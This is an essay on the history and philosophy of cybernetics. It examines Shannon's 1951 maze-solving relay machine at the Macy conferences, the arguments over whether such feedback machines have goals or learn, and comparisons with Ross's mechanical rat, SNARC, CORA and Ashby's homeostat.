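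Savage was partly right, because the old directions stayed in the relays and still determined which way the finger turned first. But exploration began by turning away from those directions, so any part of the old solution survived only by luck. The machine could not identify the part that was still good, which was presumably what Teuber wanted to know.

Bigelow suggested that the machine could go back to the start, keep the remembered choice at the first square, and try changing the choices one square at a time, instead of giving up the whole solution. The finger machine could not have done this as built, because no relay recorded where a run had started. But the proposal shows that he thought the machine lacked a way to find the faulty step and leave the others alone.

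He also raised the matter of the shortest route. Shannon did not claim that the machine could find it. The machine stops at the first solution and does not record its length, so it could not compare two routes even if it found both.

Savage took this further with the example of a potato peeler. Someone with a working peeler has to judge when it is worth looking for a better one. The answer depends on how many potatoes are left, how much faster a better peeler might be and how long the search would take. Even a machine that could find the shortest route would not have solved Savage's problem, because it might spend more moves looking for a short cut than the short cut would ever save. Shannon's machine could not make this judgment. It searched until it found the goal, and after that it searched again only if the counter set off a new search.

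Savage asked whether the counter let the machine recognize that it was "psycho", or only that it had been going too long. Shannon agreed that it was only the latter.

Shannon's machine used a counter to get out of loops, but it could have been wired to detect them directly. Suppose each square had one more relay, which closed when the finger passed through under the goal strategy. If the finger entered a square whose relay was already closed, it would have to be in a loop. The stored directions around the loop would be the ones it had just used, so none of them would be blocked, and it would keep following them until somebody moved a wall. A machine with these relays could give up after one lap instead of six. But it would need 25 more relays, a third more than Shannon's had, whereas counting to 24 takes only five binary digits.

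### Which of the mental words did any work

One way to test the vocabulary is to replace each expression with a description of the circuit and see what goes missing.

| Speaker | Expression | What the machine did |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon | it "remembers" the solution | The relays kept their positions, and the goal strategy tried the stored directions first |
| Shannon | it makes a "decision" in each square | The circuit selected the next direction in a fixed order |
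| Savage | its mind is "blank" | It had not reached a goal since Shannon switched it on |
| Gerard | it has "a neurosis" | Four stored directions led round in a circle |
| Frank | it is "all too human" | With no goal in the maze, it repeated its search |

Replacing "forget" with a description of what the machine does loses nothing needed to predict the finger's next move. The description is better, because Shannon used "forget" for two different events. The relays lost their record of the maze when he switched the machine off. They kept it when the counter ended the goal strategy, but the machine stopped following it.

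"Think" is harder to do without. With the motors reversed, each relay would still work as wired, and a list of relay positions wouldn't reveal the fault. To find it, someone would have to compare the stored direction with the direction in which the finger actually moved. Shannon needed a word for a record that can be wrong about the maze, but "record" would have worked as well as "think". The useful idea is therefore error, which doesn't require a mind.

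McCulloch's comparison was more ambitious. Shannon had explained that nobody could tell from the memory where the finger had come from. McCulloch said that this was like a man who knows the town, and can get from any place to any other without always remembering how he went. The comparison is accurate about the forgotten route, but it claims too much about the machine's ability to get around. The machine could go from any square it had visited to only one goal, and it had to search again if Shannon moved that goal. A man who could find his way only to the station would not know the town. The comparison is still useful because it is specific enough that anyone with the machine could have tested it by moving the goal.

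The argument for the term "neurosis" depends on the discussion that followed, since the word adds nothing to "vicious circle" as a description of the loop. Within a few exchanges, Savage was asking if the machine could recognize its own condition, a question more natural to ask about a patient than a circuit. The order of the exchanges makes it plausible that Gerard's remark prompted the question, but the transcript cannot prove it, and an engineer could have asked the same thing in other words.

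### The editors' defence of the comparison

In their introduction to the volume, *A Note by the Editors* (1951), Mead, Teuber and von Foerster concede that anybody who wants to understand the organism should study the organism and not computers, and that the differences between levels of organization may be more than quantitative. But they defend the machines as analogies, which they consider helpful as far as they hold and "no less helpful whenever they break down". Finding out where a nervous system differs from a machine takes experiments, which they believe nobody would have thought of without the analogy.

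The session supports this modest claim fairly well. Savage's question about the counter applies equally to a rat that keeps running a route that no longer leads to food. The rat might give up because it detects the repetition, or merely because it has gone unrewarded for long enough. An experimenter could try to separate these explanations by varying the length of the circuit. The editors' argument would be stronger if they could cite an experiment that somebody carried out because of Shannon's machine, but the session contains only questions.

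### Hayles's reading

Hayles thinks the editors' position is naive. In her view, an analogy of this kind carries assumptions from one side to the other even when people reject it. Saying that a chicken is not like a tractor still describes the chicken in terms of the tractor. Likewise, she argues, comparing human intelligence with an intelligent machine turns the human into a special kind of information machine, whether or not the speaker finds them alike. She sees in Shannon's machine the assumptions that humans and machines both seek goals, learn through corrective feedback and tend towards a stable state when working properly.

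She made the same argument earlier, in almost the same words, in *Boundary Disputes* (Hayles, 1994). There she describes two clusters of ideas that competed at the conferences. One centred on homeostasis, an organism's ability to keep itself stable, and the other on reflexivity, which she defines as turning a system's rules back on itself so that its behaviour becomes more complex. She reads the looping machine as a case where reflexivity is defined, in terms of homeostasis, as an illness that makes a system neurotic.

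The transcript fits the first part of this reading better than the second. The participants do carry assumptions between living things and machines, mostly without arguing for them. Savage talks about conditioning and a blank mind as if those terms needed no explanation when applied to relays, and nobody objects. Gerard moves easily from crossed motor connections to crossed nerves.

The loop isn't reflexive by Hayles's own definition, because the machine's rules do not act on themselves and its behaviour becomes simpler, a circle of four squares. It is also about as stable as the machine ever gets. What Gerard called a neurosis was the machine keeping too firmly to an old solution, and Shannon fixed this with a circuit that forced it to change. Teuber, Bigelow and Savage then asked how the machine might adapt better. This discussion fits poorly with the idea that the group believed a healthy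 system is a stable one.

Hayles also leaves out the counter and describes the finger as circling "endlessly". She says that the machine remembers previous search patterns and repeats them or not according to whether they succeeded. In fact, the circuit keeps the same stored directions after a success and only changes how it uses them. Leaving out the counter makes the demonstration seem to be about a machine that breaks down, but much of the discussion was about how the machine recovered and how crudely it did so.

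Hayles's broader claim, that such comparisons changed how people thought about humans, needs evidence from outside this session. In these eight pages, the participants nearly always apply ideas about people and animals to the machine, rather than the reverse. Hayles does cite an example from social theory, a 1949 book by the philosopher F. S. C. Northrop that draws on the McCulloch–Pitts model of the nerve cell, but it appeared before Shannon showed his maze solver at the conferences. If accepting and rejecting the analogy both count as evidence of its influence, it is hard to see what a participant could have said that would count against her claim.

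Shannon did not object to the word "neurosis" and replied with a single word, though he could resist a comparison that he thought went too far. Hayles reports that at the same conference Shannon told Bavelas he did not see "too close a connection" between information in communication engineering and Bavelas's work on how groups communicate. Shannon was careful with the term "information" because he had given it an exact mathematical meaning.

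## Whether a feedback machine can have a goal: the philosophical arguments

Julian Bigelow suggested to Shannon how the machine might repair a faulty solution. Eight years earlier, he had helped to define purpose for machines. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) argued that some machines have purposes built into the way they work. They explained this by negative feedback, in which a system measures the difference between its present state and a target and acts to reduce it.

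Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their 1943 paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor. A shell took up to 20 seconds to reach the right height, according to Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, so a gunner had to aim at where the aircraft would be by then. Many of the paper's examples are pursuits of this kind, in which the pursuer can detect its target from a distance. Shannon's machine is a hard case for the paper's definitions because its goal was a stationary piece of metal that it could not detect until its finger touched it.

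### What the 1943 definitions require

The philosopher Christian Wolff coined the word "teleology" in 1728 for the part of natural philosophy that explains the ends of things, according to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990). Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow thought teleology had been discredited mainly because people took it to mean that a later event causes an earlier one. They dropped backward causation from the concept, and in their sense a teleological machine can be completely deterministic, as Shannon's was.

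Their method ignores what is inside the object. An investigator records what the object does to its surroundings, which outside events affect it, and how the two are related. Any change in an object relative to its surroundings counts as behaviour. This definition is too broad to be useful, so they narrow it in steps.

| Class of behaviour | Requirement | Examples from 1943 | Finger machine |
|---|---|---|---|
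| Active | The object supplies the energy for what it does | A thrown object fails | Passes, because its motors drive the finger |
| Purposeful | An observer may interpret the behaviour as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation to something else | A clock fails; a target-seeking torpedo passes | Passes, if the final condition is touching the goal piece |
| Teleological | The remaining error relative to the goal controls the behaviour | A machine that steers by the light of its target passes | Fails |
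| Predictive | The object allows for where the goal will be | An amoeba fails; a cat chasing a mouse passes | Fails |

The clock does not count as having a goal, although a clockmaker built it for a purpose, because no particular final condition ends its movement. The gun doesn't either, since someone can use it to hit a target or to shoot at random. The torpedo does, because its steering mechanism makes seeking a target part of how it works. Shannon's machine is closer to the torpedo than to the gun, because its own wiring stops the motors at the goal and switches it to the goal strategy.

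The finger differs from a homing torpedo in how it reaches its goal. The torpedo detects that it is off course, turns its rudder to reduce the error and measures again. The finger gets signals from walls but none from the goal until it touches it. In the six-square maze, the finger's distance from the goal, counted in moves along the passages, goes 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. When it first reaches b, it is one move from the goal, but it then leaves for the dead end.

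Rosenblueth and colleagues considered behaviour with continuous feedback from the goal more effective than behaviour without it, particularly when the goal moves. That is reasonable for torpedoes in open water, but in a maze such feedback can be a handicap. If a machine could sense the direction of the goal at c and always headed straight for it, it would get stuck at f, which is next to c but on the other side of a wall. It would press against the wall for ever. Shannon's machine gets out of f because it can't sense the goal's direction and tries the other exits.

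Reversing a connection is a good test of whether a machine depends on negative feedback. If an engineer reverses the rudder control in a homing torpedo, every correction increases the error and the torpedo turns away from the ship. The finger's search has no equivalent control to reverse. Shannon could have made the search turn clockwise instead of counterclockwise, and the finger would still have reached the goal. His remark to the meeting about reversing both the motors and the position switches is weaker evidence, because two reversals would also cancel out in a torpedo.

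### The snake and the frog

The 1943 paper appears to contradict itself. It divides purposeful behaviour into kinds with and without feedback, then adds that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back". Its example of a snake striking at a frog suggests a way to reconcile the two claims. The strike is too fast for the snake to correct midway, so it counts as behaviour without feedback. But the snake presumably saw the frog before striking, and the paper requires only that signals from the goal direct the behaviour "at some time".

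Shannon's machine does worse than the snake on its first run, because it gets no signal from the goal until the search is over. The second run is more like the snake's strike, since the finger has already touched the goal once and returns to the same square without any further signal from it. If Shannon moves the goal piece between runs, the finger still goes to the old square, unless the new position is on the way.

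The machine contains a sort of negative feedback loop, because touching a wall makes the finger back away, which breaks the contact. McCulloch and Pitts's *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* calls negative feedback "appetitive" when its circuit runs partly outside the system. The wall loop seems to qualify, because it runs through the maze. However, it only returns the finger to the middle of a square, where it touches nothing. *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*, a paper McCulloch read in September 1952, describes appetitive circuits as "error operated from some target, or goal, in the environment". Shannon's machine has no circuit that works this way with the metal goal piece as its target.

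Feedback theory also gives an exact account of how such control goes wrong, and the finger's "vicious circle" does not fit it. For McCulloch and Pitts, the gain of a loop is the ratio of a disturbance's size when it returns to its starting point to its original size. Feedback regulates only if it opposes the change and its gain is less than one. At a gain of one the system keeps oscillating, and above one the swings grow. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought they saw this in patients with damage to the cerebellum, which helps control movement. These patients' hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass to their lips. The finger does not overshoot anything as it goes around its loop, and only follows its stored directions.

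### Taylor's attack and the reply

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, attacked the definitions in 1950. The October issue of Philosophy of Science carried his criticism, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and his rejoinder.

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, points out that if behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, a still object "behaves" when the things around it move. In Shannon's maze, the goal piece would be behaving whenever the finger moved. This does little harm to the classification, because the goal piece supplies no energy and the next step excludes it.

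Taylor's complaint about the word "correlation" is more serious. The 1943 paper defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation" with something else, but Taylor objects that it never explains the term. In ordinary usage, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship, and anything that stops moving ends up in some relationship to the things around it. In his rejoinder, Taylor cites C. A. Mace's argument that one could select any actual outcome as the goal of a process that looks teleological.

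The second run of Shannon's machine is much better evidence of a goal than the first, even though the first looks more like seeking. Suppose a worn part jams the finger whenever it enters one particular square. Exploration eventually takes the finger to every square it can reach, so without a goal piece to stop it earlier, it will end up in the faulty square from any starting point. An observer who saw only first runs could conclude that the machine was looking for that square. Later runs would show otherwise, because the machine keeps exploring after a jam, whereas after touching a real goal it switches strategy and goes straight back to it.

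Taylor also argued, in Malapi-Nelson's account, that a torpedo towed by a rope fixed to a ship would count as teleological, since it would reach the ship and the rope would correct any drift. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow can answer that the energy comes from outside the torpedo, so its behaviour is passive and cannot be purposeful. But Taylor could change the example by putting a winch inside the torpedo to wind in the rope, so that the torpedo supplied its own energy.

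A defender who wants to exclude the winch has to distinguish a pull from a signal. McCulloch does this when he writes that negative feedback returns information about the outcome of an earlier act, rather than energy. A rope drags the torpedo towards the ship, while a steering signal only sets the rudder. The distinction seems right, but it is hard to draw without examining how the torpedo works, which the 1943 method was supposed to leave out.

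Using feedback to identify goals raises a further difficulty. Taylor suggests that negative feedback means that the effects of an object's behaviour act back on it to oppose whatever it is doing. His paraphrase omits the goal, whereas the 1943 definition refers to error relative to "a relatively specific goal". But a definition that already mentions a goal cannot be used to identify that goal. An engineer could answer that a loop's target is the state in which its corrections stop. This works for a thermostat, but for the wall loop in Shannon's machine that state is the middle of a square, not the goal of the maze.

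In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener began their reply to Taylor by listing what he had criticized, including their definition of behaviour, their use of "correlation" and their claim that a system may reach a final condition. They remarked that he seemed to object to almost everything in the paper he was criticizing. Malapi-Nelson reports that they dismissed some of his points as merely verbal and others as not worth answering.

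Their central argument was that if purpose is to be a scientific term, observers must be able to recognize it from the act itself, whatever the actor is made of. Anyone who infers from a cat's movements that it is after a mouse should draw the same kind of inference about a machine that moves the same way. This is a good answer to the objection that relays cannot have purposes because they are made of metal. But it doesn't help an observer choose between two descriptions of the goal, and that problem was the harder part of Taylor's criticism.

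Malapi-Nelson thinks their strongest point was that Taylor relied on a Newtonian picture of causation, which does not suit complex systems. The point is weak when applied to Shannon's machine, because its relays operate in a sequence that anyone can write down, and writing it down does not settle the dispute about the machine's goal.

### Taylor's own account of purpose

Rosenblueth and Wiener had complained that Taylor offered no account of purpose of his own. In his rejoinder, Taylor admitted that this was fair and proposed that an agent acts purposefully when it desires something, believes that a course of behaviour will help to bring it about, and behaves accordingly. He added that agents do not need to watch their own behaviour to find out what they are trying to do.

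He also did not think that self-regulating machines had to be described in terms of purpose. R. B. Perry had discussed almost the same thesis in 1917, with thermostats and steam-engine governors among his examples. Three years earlier, Stevenson Smith had described similar processes simply as "auto-adjustment". Smith's term describes the regulation well, so anyone who prefers "purpose" has to explain what that word adds.

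Taylor's account seems to exclude Shannon's machine, even though he allowed beliefs to be tacit. If a chair collapses under a man, we can say he believed it would hold him, even if he never thought about it. That belief is connected to much else that he does. If he noticed a crack in the chair, he would sit somewhere else and perhaps warn his friends. The direction the machine stores for square b affects only which exit the finger tries first there, so it is weak grounds for saying that the machine tacitly believes east is the way out.

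Another question is whether goals require beliefs at all. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett expects the concepts of belief and desire to apply strongly to people and apes, less strongly to monkeys, and only in weaker forms to simpler animals. He places these concepts within a broader theory of goals, which he bases on work by the philosopher Charles Taylor. The basic idea is that if an animal tends to do whatever would bring about a particular result in its situation, and changes its action when the situation changes, we have grounds for calling that result its goal.

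The finger meets Bennett's condition only as long as nobody moves anything, because its choice of direction depends on where the last search ended. When the finger is at b and the goal is at c, going east would bring it to the goal. On the first run it goes south, and on the second it goes east. If Shannon then moves the goal piece to f, south becomes the right way, but the finger still goes east.

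### A goal that isn't there

Thomas Simon notes that several philosophers, including R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, tried to analyse goal-direction without mentioning purposes. Israel Scheffler raised two problems for accounts based on feedback in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959).

One problem is that the goal object may be missing. A cat can wait for a mouse at an empty hole, and a person can search every pocket for keys that are still at home. If purposeful behaviour must be directed at a relation with another object and guided by signals from it, neither the cat nor the person is acting purposefully, because there is no object there to send the signals. That can't be right, since looking for lost keys is clearly purposeful.

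Von Foerster's question about a maze with no goal gives a mechanical version of the problem. In the six-square maze, the finger starts at d and makes the same first seven moves whether or not there is a goal piece at c. Until it reaches c, every relay is in the same position in both cases. Anyone who thinks the machine has a purpose only when the goal piece is present must therefore say that its purpose depends on something that has not yet affected it.

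A defender of the 1943 paper can avoid this problem by treating the goal as a condition rather than an object. Even when the maze contains no goal piece, the machine would stop if it touched one. An investigator can confirm this from outside by putting a goal piece in, so the defender can keep the behaviouristic method. But the defender has to give up the requirement that the machine receive signals from the goal, and with it the claim that negative feedback makes behaviour purposeful.

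Richard Taylor can explain how someone looks for keys that are not there, because people can want things that are absent. But he has to deny that Shannon's machine is looking for anything in either maze, because it has no desires. Shannon's comment that it would still be looking for the goal would then be a loose way of saying that the motors keep running. This position is consistent, but Taylor still needs a way to tell which things have desires, and he cannot get one from the finger's behaviour.

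Scheffler's other objection is that the same behaviour can satisfy the definition for several goals. When the finger reaches the goal piece, it enters a certain square, lights a lamp, rings a bell and stops. A definition that mentions only the final condition does not determine which of these is the goal.

Some candidates for the machine's goal are easy to rule out by experiment. If Shannon unscrews the lamp and disconnects the bell, the machine still stops. If he moves the goal piece to another square, it stops there instead. The remaining candidates are touching the metal and closing the electrical circuit, which normally happen together. To separate them, somebody could close the goal circuit with a loose wire while the finger was elsewhere in the maze. The machine would stop and switch to the goal strategy as if it had succeeded. The closed circuit therefore ends the search, and touching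 the metal is only the usual way to close it.

McCulloch and Pitts had anticipated part of this answer. They argued that which goal a machine has depends on what it can compute from the distinctions it can make. Shannon's machine can distinguish a goal piece from a wall, because they close different circuits, but not from a loose wire. There is therefore no basis for saying that it seeks the goal piece rather than the loose wire.

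### Dennett and the use of goal talk

Daniel Dennett asked what we gain by describing a system as having a goal. In *Intentional Systems* (1971) and *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed. From the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs and desires, and predict that it will act rationally on them. Someone who cannot follow a chess program can still predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win. Dennett held that if this strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and over a wide range, the system really does have beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters.

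Anyone who takes the intentional stance, supposing that the machine wants to reach the goal and knows the way, will correctly predict the finger's route on its second run through an unchanged maze. The stance works badly after somebody moves a wall. A traveller who wanted to reach G and kept coming back to A would soon try the other road out of A, but the finger passes through A repeatedly until the step counter interrupts the loop. The finger also never stops searching a maze that has no goal, whereas a rational searcher would eventually conclude that there was nothing to find.

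We can predict all of these cases from the design stance, using only the two strategies, the stored directions and the counter, and a patient person can do it by hand. Shannon's machine is a poor candidate for having a goal by Dennett's standard, because the intentional stance predicts less and saves little work. Researchers have since tried to measure goal-directedness by comparing explanations in a similar way.

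Critics object that Dennett's view makes having a goal depend on the observer's ignorance. An engineer who understands the whole circuit no longer needs the intentional stance, but it would be strange if the machine lost its goal because he understood it. Dennett's best reply is that patterns in a system's behaviour exist whether or not anybody uses them, and that someone who tracks only the parts would miss them.

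Shannon's machine does have a pattern of this kind. A machine that searched at random but kept its last exits would share it, and a list of relay movements would not show what the two had in common. But "follow the last exit from each square" describes the pattern completely, without mentioning a goal. So Dennett can answer the objection in general, but his answer does not make a good case for this machine.

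### McCarthy and the thermostat's beliefs

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that it is legitimate to attribute a belief to a machine if the attribution gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The attribution is useful if it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. His simplest example was a thermostat, which he said could believe that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. He agreed that we can understand a thermostat without attributing beliefs to it, but he thought that simple cases made it easier to see what attribution involves.

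On this approach, we might say that when the relays for square b store east, the machine believes that going east from b leads to the goal. This reading is problematic because the relays for unvisited squares hold leftover directions, so the machine would have beliefs about every square of a maze that Shannon had not yet built.

The exploration strategy is harder to interpret, because it turns the finger away from the stored direction. If the relays meant that the goal lay to the east, the machine would be avoiding its goal. It makes more sense to read them as a record of the direction in which the finger last left each square, which is correct for any visited square under both strategies. A belief about the way to the goal would also have to involve the relay that selects the goal strategy. McCarthy could accept this, because he allowed attributions of belief to depend on the state of the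 whole machine.

John Searle objected in 1980 that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that attributes beliefs to thermostats is mistaken from the start. McCarthy's strongest answer is that he attributed only a few limited states to thermostats, not a human mind or any experience, and that anyone can check whether those attributions fit what thermostats do.

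That answer works better for the thermostat than for the maze solver. A person who believes that going east from b leads to c can also work out that going west from c leads back to b, which Shannon's machine cannot do. Saying the machine "believes" east is the way therefore suggests abilities it lacks, and fails McCarthy's own test unless "believes" means only that the machine has stored a direction.

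### Shannon's goal or the machine's

A sceptic can accept the account of how the machine worked and still insist that the only goal involved was Shannon's. He chose the piece of metal, called it the goal and added a bell so that people would notice when the finger touched it. If he had called it "the obstacle", the relays would have worked the same way. Taylor similarly doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly introducing human purposes.

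The simplest form of this objection is wrong because the condition that ends the search is part of how the machine works, even if the people watching decide whether to call it a goal. Suppose Shannon had accidentally swapped the connections for walls and goal pieces. The machine would have stopped at the first wall it touched and backed away from the goal piece, even though Shannon still wanted it to find the goal piece. An observer could discover this by moving the walls and the goal piece around, without knowing what Shannon wanted.

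It also doesn't matter much that somebody else put the condition there. People get their hunger from evolution and some of their ambitions from their parents, but the hunger and the ambitions are still theirs. If goals that came from outside didn't count, people would have very few.

A stronger argument for the sceptic is that a failed search has almost no effect on the machine. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) observes that the debate about purpose in living things has long centred on how far organisms resemble artefacts. They differ in how failure affects them. An animal that never finds food dies, and a person who cannot finish a crossword may be annoyed. A finger that searches all afternoon in a maze with no goal ends up in the same condition as one that rang its bell on the seventh move, apart from some wear on the motors.

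## Whether the machine learned: comparison with other machines of the period

A machine might learn without having a goal of its own, so the argument about purpose doesn't settle whether Shannon's machine learned anything. A workable definition of learning has to include a rat that masters a maze and exclude the telephone relay that marks a line as engaged. Richard Wallace, who built a maze-solving computer in 1952, defined learning, according to Cyberneticzoo's *1952*, as the ability to modify a response to a stimulus because of past experience with it. This definition is too broad, because the telephone relay meets it. The finger machine also meets it in a maze with no goal. Its relays hold its last exit from each square, so it usually leaves by a different side the next time, but these changes don't make it better at anything.

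A stricter definition of learning requires that behaviour improve with experience, that the improvement last and transfer to cases the learner has not met, and that the learner be able to revise what it has learned when the world changes.

### Shannon's machine on the four tests

The finger machine improves after a single run through a maze. Its second run is free of mistakes and every later run repeats it, whereas a rat's errors usually fall over many trials. The improvement does not carry over to other mazes. Even after solving a hundred, the machine is no better at searching the next, because the directions left in its memory have nothing to do with the new walls. It shows none of the "learning to learn" that Bateson had asked about at the first Macy conference.

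The memory lasts only while the machine has power. This limit comes more from the relays Shannon chose than from his method, since switches that kept their positions without current could have stored the same directions.

Transfer depends on what changes. The machine does well from a new starting square, because every square it has visited holds a direction that leads to the goal. It does badly with a new goal. Here is the six-square maze again:

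```
a — b — c
|   |
d   e — f
```

Suppose the finger has learned to reach c from d, and Shannon moves the goal piece to f. The finger goes to c as before and does not find the goal. It backs out to b, where the stored direction sends it east to c again, and it moves back and forth between b and c until the step counter acts on the 24th move. It then explores b, a, d, a, b and e, and reaches f on move 30. A machine that had never solved this maze, with all its memories set to north, would have reached f in four moves.

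Shannon gave two accounts of what happens when the walls change. In 1951 he told Teuber that the machine could not use any of its earlier information. In *Computers and Automata*, Shannon wrote that the mouse first tries the old path, and on striking a partition starts trying other directions and revising its memory until it reaches the goal. Both can be right, depending on where the new wall is. Take the maze with a closed loop:

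```
B — A — H
|   |   |
C — D — G
```

The finger has learned the route A, B, C, D, G. If Shannon puts a wall between D and G, the finger circles until the counter switches it to exploring. If he puts the wall between A and B instead, the finger tries west at A, hits the wall, turns counterclockwise and goes south to D. South replaces west as the direction stored at A. The direction stored at D is still east, so the finger reaches G in two moves instead of four.

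The machine can still use old directions after a change, as long as the goal strategy is running and those directions lead to the goal.

### What changed inside the other machines

Other builders of the period also had machines that changed their behaviour after experience, and they stored very different things.

| Machine | The part that changes | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Smith's mechanical rat (1935) | Tabs on a rotating disk | Which way to turn at the first fork, the second fork and so on |
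| Ashby's homeostat (1948) | Four stepping switches | One setting of the whole circuit that keeps it stable |
| Shannon's finger machine (1951) | A pair of relays for each square | The last exit from that square |
| Walter's CORA (1951) | An electrical oscillation | That two signals have repeatedly come together |
| Minsky and Edmonds's SNARC (1951) | Control knobs on connections | How readily a signal passes through each connection |
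| Deutsch's maze machine (1954) | Links between units | Which landmarks come next to each other |

The idea of testing a theory of learning by building a machine is older than any of these. *The Discovery of the Artificial. Some Protocybernetic Developments 1930-1940* (Cordeschi, 1991) begins with Clark Hull, the psychologist who explained maze learning by habits. In 1929 Hull and the chemist H. D. Baernstein announced an electrical model of Pavlov's conditioned reflex, in which a dog starts to salivate at the sound of a bell after often hearing it before being fed. The button that stood for the food always lit a lamp. The button that stood for the bell at first only warmed a tube of toluene and mercury. If the experimenter pressed the bell button and then the food button, current heated a second tube, the mercury in it rose and closed a contact, and for a while the bell button lit the lamp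 too.

Cordeschi found a problem in how this model matched the theory. Hull wanted to show that after training with two signals together, either one alone would produce the response, and the model did this. But it would also have responded to the second signal if the experimenter had left that signal out of the training, which fits a different principle of Pavlov's, the spread of a response to other stimuli. The lamp would have lit in both cases, so someone who watched only the lamp after training could not have known which principle the circuit followed.

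Cyberneticzoo's *1933* dates the first of Thomas Ross's maze machines to that year and describes a feeler that tracked the slots of a comb-shaped maze. Two years later, Ross and Stevenson Smith, a psychologist who had written about "auto-adjustment" before the First World War, showed a mechanical rat in Seattle. Time compared the rat to a three-wheeled roller skate loaded with motors, electromagnets and switches, and reported that it had taken five years to perfect. Smith gave most of the credit to Ross, then a student at the University of Washington.

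The rat's maze had twelve forks, each with one blind branch. On its first run the machine entered every blind branch, backed out and went on. At each fork it set one of twelve tabs on a disk that turned once over the course of the maze. On the second run the tabs steered it past all the blind branches. A press report, *Mechanical Rat Finds Way in Maze*, gives the maze's length as 40 feet and also describes the second run as free of mistakes.

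Shannon's machine, like Ross's, made one run with errors and then one without, but Ross's disk stored a list of turns in order. If the rat had been placed at the seventh fork with the disk at its starting position, it would have used the tab for the first fork. Shannon's finger could start anywhere it had already been, because its memory was organized by place. Even this test might not have distinguished the two machines on Ross's track, because Cordeschi describes all the blind branches as being on the right. If so, all twelve tabs ended up in the same position, and a machine that always turned left would have done as well.

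Ross quoted people who said a machine could never behave intelligently, and presented his machine as one that could. He wrote more cautiously in 1935 that he hoped to test theories of thought by building machines on their principles and comparing their behaviour with that of intelligent creatures, while noting that this would show nothing about the physical structure of the brain. The more cautious claim holds up better, since a dozen tabs were enough for the rat to make a perfect second run.

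Another machine of 1935 came closer to what Hull meant by habit. Douglas Ellson, also a psychologist, arranged three electromagnets of different strengths around a hanging iron pendulum. When he closed the circuit, the pendulum swung to the strongest magnet. An automatic device then weakened any magnet that was not the goal and strengthened the one that was, so after several trials the pendulum went straight to the magnet that had at first been weakest. Success therefore changed the strength of the response, whereas the relays in Shannon's direction memory store a wrong turn in the same way as a right one.

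SNARC used the same principle on a larger scale. Marvin Minsky, later one of the founders of artificial intelligence, built it with Dean Edmonds in 1951, and Cyberneticzoo's *1963* calls it the first artificial neural network. Minsky described it thirty years later to Jeremy Bernstein for a New Yorker profile. The machine had about forty units, connected largely at random. A knob on each connection set the probability that a signal would get through. Lights showed the position of an imaginary rat in a maze, and when the rat did well, a motor turned up the knobs of the connections that had just carried signals. The rat began by moving at random and gradually came to favour the moves that had led to success. Minsky also recalled that the machine went on working with some of its parts broken. Shannon's machine could not have tolerated much of that, because one faulty relay gives the wrong direction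 for a whole square.

In his 1954 doctoral thesis, Minsky presented such networks as an approach to modelling the brain, but SNARC's imaginary rat was too little evidence for that claim. SNARC did show that a machine of the period could improve gradually through reward, as psychologists thought animals did.

Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, had built wheeled robots, his "tortoises", that steered towards light and backed away from obstacles. He did not try to make them solve mazes. He could connect a tortoise to a circuit called CORA, short for Conditioned Reflex Analogue. When he blew a whistle just before showing the tortoise a light, the circuit prolonged the effect of the whistle until it overlapped with that of the light, and added up the overlaps over repeated pairings. When the total passed a threshold, a slowly fading oscillation began, and as long as it lasted the tortoise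 responded to the whistle as it did to the light. Without further pairings, the oscillation died away and the tortoise stopped responding to the whistle.

ROS's *Machina speculatrix* (2021) compares the training to how Pavlov trained his dogs and mentions a second circuit that let Walter teach two associations, though it marks the passage as needing a citation. IASLonline instead describes CORA as a robot that memorized the positions of obstacles, which seems to be a misunderstanding. If Walter whistled whenever the tortoise bumped into something, the tortoise would later back away when it heard the whistle, wherever it was. It had no record of where the obstacles were.

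Walter called his 1951 article on CORA "A Machine That Learns". The title is fair by the four tests, within narrow limits. CORA's response to the whistle improved if the whistle predicted something, and because its memory faded, it dropped associations that no longer held. But the memory faded just as fast when an association still held and nobody blew the whistle. Shannon's relays had the opposite fault, keeping directions even when they no longer worked.

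### The homeostat at the March 1952 conference

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, made the boldest claim and had the machine that looked least like an animal. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) assumed that the nervous system is a mechanism and tried to explain how it produces adaptive behaviour. His demonstration was the homeostat, a machine made of four boxes, each with a pivoting magnet on top whose wire dipped into a trough of water. Each magnet's position determined how much current its box sent to the other three, so each magnet moved the others.

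According to Malapi-Nelson, each box contained a stepping switch with 25 positions, wired to values that Ashby took from a published table of random numbers. These values determined how strongly, and in which direction, the box responded to the currents it received. If a magnet swung 45 degrees from the centre, the switch moved to its next position, and it kept stepping until the magnets settled. The four switches together gave 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. If someone reversed the currents or turned off a box, the machine would usually hunt for a while and then bring its needles back to the middle. Ashby counted some boxes as the animal and the rest as its surroundings, and said that the behaviour corresponded to that of an adapted organism.

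He presented it to the ninth Macy conference on 20 March 1952, a year after Shannon's demonstration. This time the participants argued openly about whether a machine learned. The discussion fills pages 73 to 108 of the printed transactions.

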